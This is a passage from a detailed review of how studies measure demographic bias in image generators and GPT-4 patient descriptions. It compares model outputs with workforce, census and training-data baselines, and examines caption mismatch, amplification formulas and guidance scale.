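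The results for pilots show the same conflict. The three older versions of Stable Diffusion depicted 80% to 88% of pilots as men, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium depicted 98% as men, which Gupta and Brown call a notable regression. Yet by their own figure, 9% of pilots are women, so the older versions' share of women was 3 to 11 percentage points too high and the new version's was 7 points too low.

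According to the abstract, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 points on average. The 46-point figure comes from SDXL in the ten historically female jobs alone, and the range across all 20 jobs is 20 to 31 points. Men still made up 57.6% of the people shown in those ten jobs. Women were 31% of SDXL's hair stylists, compared with 92% in the workforce.

Gupta and Brown also conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. For each job, they calculated the standard deviation of the men's share across the five prompts. The average rose from 9.6 points in the oldest version to 13.3 in the newest. But each share comes from only 20 images. Even if wording had no effect, the standard deviation between sets of 20 images would be about 11 points for a share near 50% and about 5 for a share near 95%. The newest version moved several historically female jobs toward 50%, which would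 raise the measured sensitivity even without any effect of wording. This could also explain why the historically female jobs looked more sensitive than the male ones.

The 10-point margin for each job may be too narrow, because the images for all five prompts started from the same 20 patterns of random noise. Similar prompts that start from the same noise may well produce similar people, and 100 such images would then contain less information than 100 independent ones.

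Gupta and Brown added a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs, with 20 images per job. It produced about 70% men, compared with about 84% for the four Stable Diffusion versions in the same jobs. They treat this result as exploratory. The sample was small, and they had picked the five jobs because they were the most stereotyped in the Stable Diffusion results, which tends to make any model tested afterwards look less stereotyped by comparison.

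### Thirteen models and two workforces

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) is a wider but shallower audit. It used 75 software-generated prompts, 25 each for stereotypically male, stereotypically female and neutral professions. Each of the 13 models made one image per prompt, except that two models refused a total of ten prompts, leaving 965 images. A language model classified whether each image showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of the 140 images checked.

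Contreras also used four language models to find the baselines. Each looked up the percentage of men in each profession, in the United States and worldwide, and Contreras took the median. The answers were usually within a few percentage points of one another, which is some reassurance, but the models may have drawn on the same web pages and so could all give the same wrong figure.

| Professions | Men in the US workforce | Men in the world workforce | Men in the images | Gap from US | Gap from world |
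|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 84.5% | 93.0% | +11.9 | +8.5 |
| Neutral | 49.8% | 52.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 | +15.5 |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 19.7% | 22.5% | +5.5 | +2.8 |

All the gaps are positive, so the images contain more men than either workforce in every category. For the last row, the paper reports a gap of 5.6 points from the US figure, averaged by profession, but says that the generators produced fewer men than in the labor data and so amplified the stereotype. Its percentages show that they produced more men. The gap in that row is also small enough to be due to chance, according to the paper's test.

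The figures fit what Kay and colleagues called uniform under-representation of women better than they fit stereotype exaggeration. Exaggeration would have pushed men's share of the stereotypically female jobs below 17%. The largest gap is also in the neutral professions, which have no stereotype to exaggerate.

Changing from the American to the world workforce reduces each gap by about 3 points. For one model, it also reverses the published verdict. Contreras gives each model an amplification score, which compares how far the images and the workforce are from an even split:

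score = (distance of the images from 50% ÷ distance of the workforce from 50% − 1) × 100

A model's score is the average of its results for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed 88% men in the first group and 24% in the second.

| Baseline | Stereotypically male | Stereotypically female | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | (38 ÷ 31.1 − 1) × 100 = +22 | (26 ÷ 33.0 − 1) × 100 = −21 | +0.6 |
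| World | (38 ÷ 34.5 − 1) × 100 = +10 | (26 ÷ 30.3 − 1) × 100 = −14 | −2.0 |

By these scores, the same images slightly amplify bias relative to the US and slightly reduce it relative to the world. Neither result means much, because each category has only 25 images. If one more of the stereotypically male jobs had shown a man, the US score would have been +7. The average also hides a consistent error. In both categories, Imagen 4 Fast showed a share of men about 7 percentage points higher than in the US workforce, which counts as amplification for stereotypically male jobs and reduction for stereotypically female ones.

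Contreras ranks Amazon's Nova Canvas as the fairest model on a separate score based on equal shares. Nova Canvas showed 64% men in stereotypically male professions and 37.5% in stereotypically female ones. Those figures are closer to an even split than any other model's, but they are also the furthest from the US workforce when the gaps for the two categories are added together.

### Surnames, places and jobs

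Mucher and colleagues used 150 prompts, which covered 50 surnames and 50 places (such as "a person from" a given city) as well as occupations. American courts and agencies have accepted jobs, names and neighborhoods as indirect evidence of racial discrimination, and the researchers wanted an audit that public institutions could use on similar grounds. For each racial group, they picked the jobs, surnames and places with the highest representation in the census data. The prompts are therefore not a random sample of American life, and the average distances from the census depend partly on that selection.

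Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the census, with an average total variation distance of 0.452, compared with about 0.31 for Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell. All three models were close to the census for surnames strongly linked to one national origin, such as "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", which each had distances below 0.1. They did worse with surnames such as "Charles", for which the census records a larger Black share than the images showed.

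Imagen 4 Fast had the largest shortfall of Black people. Its images underrepresented them whenever their census share was above 5%, and most of all for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. The software labeled someone Black in only 172 of about 15,000 images, which is too few, across so many prompts, for sampling error to plausibly explain the shortfall.

The ranking of the three models is less certain because it depends on the country used for comparison. In some roles, including chief executive, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo showed many more Asian people than the census. Mucher and colleagues point out that a worldwide baseline would also include many more Asian people, so it would be closer to this model's output. They did not calculate distances from such a baseline, so it is unknown whether the model would still rank last.

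The researchers also measured skin tone on a lightness scale from 0 to 100. Among people labeled Black, the average was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. Two models could both match the census share and still differ this much in skin tone, because counting people by category doesn't measure variation within each category.

### Which population?

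An auditor comparing outputs with "reality" must still choose a job category, a year, a country and a type of person. The choice of job category can have a larger effect than the bias under study. In the outputs of Gupta and Brown's models, between 8% and 20% of cleaners were women, which they compared with their weighted average of 46% for janitors and maids. A lookup table on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, instead matches "cleaner" to people who clean vehicles and equipment. The other figures here come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

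| Category used for "cleaner" | Women | Gap for images with 8% to 20% women |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and equipment cleaners | 17% | −9 to +3 |
| Janitors and building cleaners, 2025 | 36% | −28 to −16 |
| Gupta and Brown's weighted average | 46% | −38 to −26 |
| Janitors and maids combined, 2025 | 55% | −47 to −35 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners, 2025 | 86% | −78 to −66 |

Gupta and Brown give the third range as 26 to 42 points, although 46 minus 8 is 38. They argue that the gap has the same direction whichever category an auditor uses. This is true for janitors and maids but not for vehicle cleaners, a category that someone did choose as the match for "a photo of a cleaner", though it is an unlikely reading of the phrase. The combined figure of 55% for janitors and maids weights each group by its number of workers, but this hardly solves the problem, since few people imagine a cleaner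 who is partly a janitor and partly a hotel maid.

The same lookup table matches "veterinarian" to veterinary technicians, who are 89.8% women, although it lists veterinarians separately at 64.2%. A generator that showed the correct share of women among veterinarians would therefore appear to underrepresent them by about 26 points. "Teacher" has no single correct match. In 2025, women were 52.3% of postsecondary teachers, 56.5% of secondary teachers, 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers, and 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium depicted 55% of teachers as women, which is 19 points below the 74% that Gupta and Brown used but within 2 points of the figure for secondary teachers.

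The year of the statistics usually matters less. For most of the jobs in Gupta and Brown's list, their 2023 figures are within about 5 points of the 2025 table. Judges are an exception. Gupta and Brown give 34% women, the 2025 table has 50.5%, and the lookup table has 58.0%. The real share of women judges did not change that much. The official category also covers magistrates and other judicial workers, and it had only 57,000 people in 2025. Labor figures come from a household survey and have sampling errors, so the differences could come from the category's definition, the small number of people behind the estimate, or both. Technical writers and opticians, two of the jobs in which Naik and Nushi found that DALL-E 2 particularly underrepresented women, are similarly small occupations, with 54,000 and 50,000 workers.

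Comparisons by race depend on the country chosen and on its official definitions. Gupta and Brown's software labeled 59.1% of all the people in their images white, and they conclude that no version was substantially diverse "by any reasonable measure". They did not compare this share with a population. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 76% of employed Americans as White, including most Hispanic and Middle Eastern workers, for whom the software had separate categories. The white share of the images is 17 points below the Bureau's figure, but adding everyone in those two categories raises it to 74%, almost the same as in the workforce. Compared with the world's population, 59% would be a large overrepresentation.

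Workers also differ from residents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 55.2% of American women and 65.2% of American men aged 16 and over have jobs. If there were equal numbers of women and men in that age group, women would be 50% of the group but 46% of its workers. The workforce is the natural comparison for a nurse or an engineer. Residents are a better comparison for "a person from Baltimore", who could be retired or still at school. Some roles fit neither population. Gupta and Brown had to compare babysitters with professional childcare workers, and an employment survey that starts at 16 leaves out younger babysitters.

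### Search results as the "real world"

Some audits call their baseline a population when it is something else. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) present a tool in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* that estimates how making generated people more varied in one attribute affects another. For example, when they asked one model for athletes of different ethnicities, it showed South Asian athletes mostly as men, so the greater ethnic variety made the gender balance worse. The tool measures an attribute's distance from an ideal distribution before and after such a change and subtracts the second distance from the first, so a positive result means an improvement.

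The ideal is normally an equal share for every option, but in an appendix Shukla and colleagues replace it with a "real-world distribution" for computer programmers. They sampled 48 pictures from Google Images and had software answer questions about each one. Most of the programmers in those pictures wore informal clothes. With this baseline, the tool scored more varied clothing as a change for the worse in two of the models.

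A sample of search results measures how often a group is depicted, not its share of the population. For gender, Shukla and colleagues could have used labor statistics, which put women at 18.5% of computer programmers in 2025. Even if women had the same share of Google's pictures, their share in a sample of 48 could easily differ by 11 percentage points.

The substitution is more understandable for clothing, because labor surveys don't record what people wear to work. The finding about informal clothes is still useful to anyone who wants generated images of programmers to resemble those in search results. But it doesn't establish how programmers dress, particularly if many of the pictures are posed stock photographs.

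### Patients in GPT-4's case descriptions

Zack and colleagues applied the same design to text in *Assessing the Potential of GPT-4 to Perpetuate Racial and Gender Biases in Health Care* (2024). They asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to write descriptions of patients with particular diseases, and compared the patients' race and gender with estimates of who has each disease in the United States. They found that the model exaggerated real differences between groups. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common among Black Americans, nearly all the invented patients were Black.

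Auditing text avoids one source of error in auditing images, because no one has to guess a person's race from a face when the description begins "a 42-year-old Black woman." The auditor only has to decide how to count descriptions that don't mention race.

The population share is easy to get wrong because medical sources often report how common a disease is within each group, while an auditor needs the group's share of all patients. Suppose a group makes up 14% of the population and a disease is three times as common in it as in everyone else. If 3% of the group and 1% of everyone else have the disease, a population of 10,000 includes 42 patients from the group and 86 others, so the group accounts for 42 ÷ 128, or 33%, of patients. A model that portrayed nearly every patient as a member of the group would greatly overstate that share, even if it had correctly learned that the disease is three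 times as common there.

The descriptions could also reasonably be compared with more than one population. Teachers who want realistic practice cases might use everyone who has the disease, or only the patients who reach a particular kind of clinic. Medical textbooks and published case reports would give a depicted share. GPT-4 may have learned its pattern from these texts, but a comparison with disease statistics cannot test that.

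### Wheelchairs as a share of disabled people

The audit that found wheelchairs in at least 98% of pictures of "a disabled man" measured wheelchair use within a group named in the prompt, so no one had to decide who looked disabled. According to estimates in Lichtenberg and colleagues, about 43% of disabled American adults have a mobility impairment. Even if everyone with a mobility impairment used a wheelchair, the rate in the pictures would be at least about 55 percentage points higher than the rate among disabled adults.

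Shukla and colleagues measured the share of disabled people among programmers, nurses and other workers. Their software checked whether each person was blind, wore a hearing aid or was in a wheelchair, and labeled everyone else "fit". A worker with epilepsy or chronic pain would count as fit, which raises the share of wheelchair users among workers counted as disabled.

With four options, their usual baseline of equal shares would mean that a quarter of the workers are blind, a quarter have a hearing aid, a quarter use a wheelchair and a quarter are fit. Three quarters would then be disabled, far above the share in any workforce.

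### Why the gap does not identify its cause

All of these audits measure how far outputs are from an outside statistic, but none measures a training share, so they cannot show whether a gap came from the data or the model. In Contreras's audit, for example, men made up 93% of the people in images of stereotypically male professions, compared with 81% in the American workforce. The audit would have produced the same result if the matching training images were 93% men and the models reproduced that share, if they were 81% men and the models added all 12 points, or if they were 97% men and the models reduced the imbalance.

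Contreras nevertheless attributes bias in these models partly to their training data, and treats the large differences between them as evidence that developers' choices matter. The second claim is reasonable, since something must explain why Nova Canvas differs so much from Recraft V3. But the developer could have balanced the data, changed the training method, or added words such as "female" to users' prompts before the model received them. Contreras thinks that rewriting prompts or filtering outputs is the most likely explanation. Auditors cannot check this through a company's public interface, because they are testing the whole service, including any steps before and after the model.

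Gupta and Brown ran Stable Diffusion on their own computer, so no company could alter their prompts or filter the results. The gaps they found therefore come from the models and their training data. Separating the models' effect from the data's also requires counting the people in the training images.

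## Comparing a model's outputs with its training data

Seshadri and colleagues could compare Stable Diffusion's output with its training pictures because the training dataset, LAION, was still public at the time. They started from earlier reports that models exaggerate the skew in their data. These reports were puzzling because a generator is trained to imitate its training pictures, so one that has learned well should show women about as often as those pictures do.

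### Sixty-two occupations

Seshadri and colleagues tested versions 1.4 and 1.5 on 62 occupations, from chief executives, who were mostly men in the training pictures, to dietitians, who were mostly women. Each version made 124,000 images across the four wordings. To find the training share for each occupation, they searched LAION for captions that named it and drew 500 of the matching pictures at random. They used CLIP software to label gender in both the generated and the training pictures. Seven people checked 200 of the images, and CLIP's labels matched the majority's judgment on 98% of them.

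Version 1.4 amplified the skew in its training data by an average of 12.57 percentage points, and version 1.5 by 12.07. These averages use the usual formula, which compares how far the outputs and the training data are from an even split. The figures below are for version 1.4 unless noted.

The formula does not show whether women gained or lost overall. Averaging the published shares over all 62 occupations does:

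| Images | Average share of women |
|---|---|
| Training pictures | 45% |
| "A photo of the face of" | 45% |
| "A photo of … smiling" | 45% |
| "A photo of … at work" | 46% |
| "A portrait photo of" | 29% |

With three of the wordings, the model hardly changed women's average share, but it pushed many occupations toward the extremes. Nurses went from 89% women in the training data to 100% in the outputs, and programmers from 23% to less than 1%. Kay and colleagues had found only weak evidence of this kind of stereotype exaggeration in search results. The wording "portrait photo" also lowered women's share in most occupations, including some where they had been the majority, such as pharmacists (from 68% to 27%).

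### What captions mention and prompts leave out

The prompts never stated a gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did, through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. Caption writers did this unevenly. Among mechanics, for example, they stated the gender of 68% of the women but only 30% of the men.

This habit changes which training share a prompt for "a mechanic" should be compared with. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the sample, or 88 of every 500. At the rates above, about 28 of those 88 women and 288 of the 412 men would have captions that do not state gender. Women would then be about 9% of the mechanics in pictures with such captions, about half their share of the whole sample.

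The engineer example works the same way. The table shows the training shares for engineers next to what the model would produce from prompts worded like each kind of caption.

| | Text states gender | Text does not state gender | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in training pictures | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Women in generated images | About 40% | 10% | About 25% |

The 40% in the bottom row is inferred from another of the study's results. Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts, and when a caption stated a gender, the model drew that gender 98% of the time.

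There is no gap in any column. The apparent amplification comes from comparing the 10% in the bottom row with the 25% in the top row. These figures differ because all of the audit's prompts leave gender out, while only half of the captions do. This difference in proportions makes the result resemble Simpson's paradox.

The example simplifies the full results for engineers. Its 10% output share is close to the 10.6% women that version 1.5 produced with the first wording. With the other three wordings, that version produced between 0% and 2% women, and version 1.4 produced between 0% and 3% with all four. Seven of the eight combinations of version and wording therefore fell about 7 to 10 points short of even a 10% training share. Caption habits explain part of the underrepresentation of women engineers, but usually not all of it.

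A word can also have different meanings in captions and prompts. Some captions containing "president" described the heads of Planned Parenthood, a local business association and India's cricket board. For the prompt "a president", the model mostly generated heads of state, often American ones. All American presidents have been men, so a lower share of women in the generated images than in the training data is unsurprising and is little evidence of how the model represents women who run associations. "Teacher" had a similar problem, since some captions described percussion and yoga teachers but the model generated people in classrooms.

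To allow for such differences, Seshadri and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each occupation and wording of the prompt, they kept the 500 captions closest to it. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704, where 1 would mean the program could not tell them apart. The captions for "president" now included "Official Portrait of President Ronald Reagan", and the training pictures also looked more like the generated ones.

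### How much amplification remains

The next table gives the average amplification in percentage points for each choice of training captions.

| Training captions used | "Face of" | "Portrait photo" | "Smiling" | "At work" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| Those that do not state gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
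| Those closest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
| Closest, without stated gender | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

Seshadri and colleagues chose the captions by their text, without looking at the gender of the people in the pictures, so narrowing the training data did not guarantee a closer match with the model's output. The gap could have grown, but it fell from 12.57 to 4.35 points, which is good evidence that mismatched text produced much of the apparent amplification.

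It is weaker evidence that the model adds nothing of its own. In the last row, the amplification was still statistically significant for "portrait photo" and "at work". For "face of" and "smiling" it was not significant, but could still be above zero. The estimate for "smiling" is 3.06 points, so if its 95% confidence interval is symmetric and includes zero, it also extends to at least 6.12. The data for "smiling" are thus compatible both with no amplification and with half the amount in the first row.

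Matching helps least with the wording "portrait photo", possibly because the model learned the phrase from captions about all kinds of people, including captions that name none of the 62 occupations. If those portraits mostly show men, the phrase could make the model more likely to depict any worker as a man, and a search restricted to captions that name the occupation would miss most of the cause. Seshadri and colleagues did not test this, though they suspect that some of the mismatch is specific to each wording.

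The text encoder may also help explain the remainder. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with an encoder taken from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on data it has not released. The encoder may have associated "engineer" with men before the rest of the model was trained on LAION images. Seshadri and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from that of the model they studied. They also kept the default guidance scale, which sets how strongly the generator pushes an image to match the prompt, so the remainder may partly depend on that choice.

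In a further test, they removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts and generating 10 images per caption. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This is their most quoted result and the easiest to over-read, because more than half of the captions state a gender, and a model that follows instructions will depict that gender whichever one it associates with an occupation such as mechanic. Among captions that do not state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but significantly above zero.

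Even the 2.05 figure partly reflects gender clues in the captions. One training caption describes a "muscular bearded athlete" drinking water in a park, which includes none of the study's listed gender terms but still implies a man. A user who types only "an athlete" gives the model no such clue. Seshadri and colleagues therefore present the test as a lower bound on amplification.

The model might also have memorized its training captions and their pictures. To check, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rephrase each caption while keeping the name of the occupation. Amplification was 0.69 points for all captions and 2.49 for those that didn't state a gender, almost the same as before, so memory of exact wording can't explain the result.

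### Occupations that changed sides

All of these averages exclude occupations where the majority gender changed between the training pictures and the output. Applying that rule to the published shares removes 14 of the 62 occupations for "face of" and 20 for "at work". For "face of", women's share changed by an average of 30 percentage points in the excluded occupations, compared with 12 in the rest.

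| Occupation | Women in training pictures | Women in images for "face of" | Change in share | Score by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 30.2% | 82.5% | +52.3 | +12.7 |
| Writer | 30.2% | 73.3% | +43.1 | +3.5 |
| Dentist | 58.6% | 41.4% | −17.2 | 0.0 |
| Graphic designer | 52.8% | 11.8% | −41.0 | +35.4 |
| Supervisor | 65.2% | 18.3% | −46.9 | +16.5 |

Dentists are a real example of the misleading zero that the formula gives when the majority changes. The exclusion hardly affects the headline figure, since including all 62 occupations raises the average for "face of" only from 10.24 to 10.80. But the average does not show that the model turned a large male majority of surgeons in its training data into a larger female majority in its outputs. Neither copying nor exaggerating the majority in the training data would produce that reversal.

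Whether an occupation changed sides sometimes depended on the prompt's wording. Women were 16% of surgeons in "portrait photo" images, so surgeons stayed in the average for that wording but dropped out for the other three. Nine occupations changed sides with every wording in version 1.4, and six did in version 1.5. Five did so in both versions: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. Seshadri and colleagues say that explaining these cases needs more research.

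The exclusion also makes the rows of the earlier table harder to compare. When captions that state gender are removed, an occupation's training share changes and can cross the 50% line, which moves the occupation into or out of the average. The rows may therefore cover somewhat different occupations, and part of the fall from 12.57 to 4.35 could come from that difference. Publishing the signed gap for all 62 occupations in every row would show how much.

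Averaging over wordings hides a similar amount of variation. Women were 2% or fewer of the mechanics with three of the wordings and 35% with "at work". The mean is 9%, the same as the rough training share for captions that do not state gender. An auditor who saw only these two figures would conclude that the model had reproduced its data, although no single wording produced a share close to 9%. For attorneys, the share of women ranged from 9% with "portrait photo" to 65% with "at work".

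### Whether matched captions are the right baseline

Matching captions to prompts clearly removes a confounder in the case of "president", because without matching, the captions and the prompt refer to different jobs. Women's share of association presidents is not comparable with their share of heads of state.

The case is less clear for engineers. Someone who types "an engineer" will rarely see women like those captioned "female engineer" in the training data. It makes no difference to that user whether the model exaggerated its data or learned accurately from captions that mention gender mostly when the engineer is a woman.

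Caption writers tend to add the word "female" to pictures of women engineers, which leads the model to associate those pictures more with "female engineer" than with "engineer" alone. This captioning habit is therefore one of the steps by which a collection with 25% women becomes an output with 10%. An analyst who compares only captions that do not state gender holds that step fixed. This is right for testing whether the model departs from what it learned from the captions, but it removes part of the effect when the question is how the share of women engineers changes between the collection and the output.

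The two comparisons also point to different remedies. If the model exaggerated imbalances in its data, a developer might change the training method or the sampling settings. If the captions are responsible, adding more pictures labeled "female engineer" would raise women's overall share of the training pictures of engineers but might barely change the outputs for the prompt "engineer". Rewriting captions would address the problem more directly, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest making them resemble the prompts people use. But deleting "female" from every caption would make the model less reliable at following prompts that specify a gender, because it learned to do so from the many captions that state one.

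The study's four prompts may also differ from everyday requests, which makes it harder to call either baseline correct. The prompts are short because researchers want to leave gender open. People who use image generators may write longer requests with details of clothing, place or mood, and those details hint at gender, as the bearded athlete does. The 4.35 points apply only to the four templates, and a fair match for everyday use would need a sample of everyday prompts.

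An auditor can avoid the dispute by reporting both training shares beside the output share. For version 1.5 and the prompt "the face of an engineer", readers would see that the training collection had a larger share of women than the output, and that the captions account for the difference. They would also see that a user who doesn't specify gender will get about nine men for every woman.

### Predicting skew across thousands of words

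Girrbach and colleagues used their labels for LAION-400M to test more broadly whether the words that appear with women in the data also produce women in the output. They combined two lists of words for people, mostly social roles such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner" but also some adjectives, and kept the 2,617 that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

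To measure output shares, they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by the word. They counted only images that showed exactly one person of recognizable gender, and kept generating until they had 100 such images or had made 500 attempts. Then they fitted a straight line to predict a word's output share from its training share. The correlation was 0.80 for both versions, and the line explained 64% of the variance (R²) for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.

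This is strong evidence that the training data matter. Words that appear with women in the captions tend to produce women in the images. The evidence covers far more than the usual few dozen occupations, and a model that assigned gender to words at random would have an R² near zero.

But R² measures how well the line predicts *differences between words*, so it doesn't show how much of the bias comes from the data. The three invented models in this table each have an R² of 100%.

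| Women in training pictures | Model that copies the data | Model that doubles the distance from 50% | Model that always shows 25 points fewer women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 35% |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 45% |

In every column, a straight line predicts the output share exactly from the training share, but only the first model reproduces its data. The second amplifies every imbalance, and the third lowers women's share for every word. Distinguishing these cases requires the line's slope and height as well as its fit. A slope of 1 through the point where both shares are 50% means the model copies its data. A slope above 1 means that differences between words are larger in the outputs than in the training data.

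The occupation shares from Seshadri and colleagues also show, in real data, that a high R² can occur alongside substantial amplification. A line fitted to all 62 occupations for the "face of" wording has an R² of 66%, almost the same as in the larger test. Its slope is about 1.25, so two occupations that differ by 10 points in the training pictures differ by about 12.5 points in the output on average. The same images gave an average amplification of more than 10 points.

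It would be just as wrong to treat the unexplained 36% as the model's own contribution. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that a significant part of bias comes from more complex effects of the data or from amplification by the model. The more complex data effects do belong in the remainder, but linear amplification, like that of the second invented model, is already included in the 64%. The remainder also contains several things that are neither data effects nor amplification.

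Chance explains only a little of the variation in output shares among words. With 100 images per word, the random error in a share has a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points. If shares vary among words about as much as they do among the 62 occupations, this error would account for only about 2% of the variance.

Mismatched captions probably account for a larger part. The training shares in this test come from all captions that contain the word, including those that state gender, while the prompts leave gender out. The same mismatch exaggerated amplification for occupations. If caption writers state gender more unevenly for some words than for others, the share from all captions will predict the output less well. Repeating the fit with only the captions that do not state gender would show how much this matters, and the labels needed already exist.

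A model can also learn associations indirectly, through other words. If "welder" often appears in captions with "factory", and pictures captioned "factory" mostly show men, the model may learn to draw male welders even if the welder pictures themselves are balanced. Girrbach and colleagues say such indirect links are a likely source of bias that their method does not capture. When they fitted curves instead of a straight line, R² rose by only one to three points, so the use of a straight line is not the main limitation.

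LAION-400M is also only a stand-in for the models' real training data. Girrbach and colleagues used it because they expected words to appear with men and women in similar proportions in both collections. Differences between the two would usually lower the fit, which is another reason not to attribute the unexplained variation to the model.

For a closer match, they also tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M itself. CLIP does not generate images, so they measured whether it rated each word as closer to photographs of women or of men. For one of these models, R² was 57%, 64% or 71%, depending on which of three sets of photographs they used. The model and its training data were the same each time, so R² cannot be the fraction of a model's bias that comes from its data.

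R² also depends on the choice of words. Including words like "grandmother" and "monk" spreads the shares out and tends to raise R², because these words are matched with the correct gender in both the data and the model's outputs for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Using a list of occupations with shares between 40% and 60% tends to lower it. For CLIP, the fit was worse with the list that contained more general words, including adjectives, which often appear in captions that are not about people.

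The same test was inconclusive for race and ethnicity because too few captions paired the listed words with pictures of people who were not White. The best evidence on how a group's share of the training data carries over into its share of the outputs is therefore limited to gender, with two categories.

### Activities and occupations in one study

Comparisons of this kind for Stable Diffusion mostly concern nouns for people. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) extends the analysis to everyday activities, objects and settings. It uses 3,217 prompts that do not state gender, with 200 images per prompt from each of five models. About 2.3 million of the resulting 3.2 million images were usable. With 200 images, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 7 points, which is small enough to detect large gaps for individual prompts.

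The study compares outputs for activities with LAION-400M and outputs for occupations with US labor statistics. It uses the term "amplification" for both comparisons, although only the first involves training data.

An early version of *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* acknowledges that it can show amplification numerically only for occupations. The paper's numerical evidence therefore shows how far the models' outputs differ from the American workforce, but it doesn't show how much of that difference was already present in the training pictures. The five models do not all share one known training set, so LAION-400M can serve only as a sample of the kind of pictures they may have learned from.

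Caption mismatch is likely to be a bigger problem for activities than for occupations. A caption writer can describe "a plumber under a sink" without mentioning gender, because the job title serves as the noun. Someone describing a person fixing a sink at home needs another noun, and the natural choices are "man", "woman", "dad" or a name. Captions that name an activity without indicating gender may therefore be rare, and the few pictures that have them may show only hands or a figure from behind. For many activities, an auditor who repeated the matching that reduced the occupation gap from 12.57 to 4.35 points might find very few pictures to count.

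## Experiments in which the training share is known

Researchers who train a small model on a purpose-built set know the training share exactly, because every picture has a label. The model learns from these labels, and the researchers use the same labels to request new pictures. They therefore don't have to decide which captions to count, a decision that can change the result when comparing Stable Diffusion with LAION. Apart from chance, any gap between the training share and the output share must come from the training process, the sampling settings or mistakes in labeling the output.

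### Early tests with faces

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, ran an early test of this kind with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They built three training sets of 12,000 faces each. Black people made up 80%, 50% and 20% of the sets, and white people made up the rest. Online workers labeled 1,000 pictures from each trained model by race. The share of Black people in each model's pictures matched the share in its training set within the margin of error, about 3 percentage points.

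Maluleke and colleagues found that truncation can make the racial makeup of a model's output differ from that of its training data. This sampling setting pulls each picture toward the model's average face, which usually makes the picture look better. One model was trained on FFHQ, a set of Flickr portraits in which 4% of the people were Black. Its output was also 4% Black without truncation, but 0% with strong truncation. In the model trained on mostly Black faces, truncation raised the share of Black faces. The workers also rated truncated pictures as higher in quality, so a developer who chose settings only for picture quality could remove a group from the output without noticing.

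Diffusion models can depart from their training shares even without such a setting. For *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained models that generate faces without a prompt. White people were 57% of one training set and 66% of the output, and women were 55% of another set and 58% of the output. The race classifier was right for 97% of test faces, so labeling errors probably don't explain the 9-point gap. Perera and Patel also trained models on balanced subsets of FFHQ. The models trained on 300 and 10,000 faces overproduced women the most, the one trained on 1,000 overproduced men, and those trained on 700 and 5,000 produced nearly equal numbers of each. This irregular pattern may partly reflect variation between training runs.

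Zhang and colleagues found shifts averaging less than 1 point for clear-cut traits. They left out prompts and guidance so that these could not affect the result. In their tests, a smaller diffusion model's output differed much more from its training data than a larger model's did, although its pictures were only slightly worse. Picture quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a model reproduces its training shares.

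### How guidance changes a share

Diffusion models that take prompts usually rely on classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + *w* × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

Here *w* is the guidance scale, which multiplies the difference between the predictions. When *w* is 1, the empty-prompt predictions cancel, so guidance is off. The default in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5.

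For the prompt "an engineer", that difference contains whatever distinguishes pictures of engineers from pictures in general, such as hard hats and blueprints. If men are more common in pictures of engineers than in pictures in general, it also contains male features. The program multiplies the difference at every step, which exaggerates the male features along with the hard hats.

A simplified calculation shows the direction of the effect. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), guidance implicitly targets a distribution in which a picture's probability is proportional to its probability under the prompt raised to the power *w*, times its probability under the empty prompt raised to the power 1 − *w*. Treating all pictures of men as one picture, and all pictures of women as another, gives

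odds with guidance = prompt odds × (prompt odds ÷ empty-prompt odds)^(*w* − 1)

where the odds are men's share divided by women's. Suppose the prompt alone produces 75% men, which is odds of 3. The table shows men's share of the guided output for three different empty-prompt shares.

| Guidance scale *w* | Empty prompt gives 40% men | Empty prompt gives 50% men | Empty prompt gives 80% men |
|---|---|---|---|
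| 1 (off) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 93% | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 63% |
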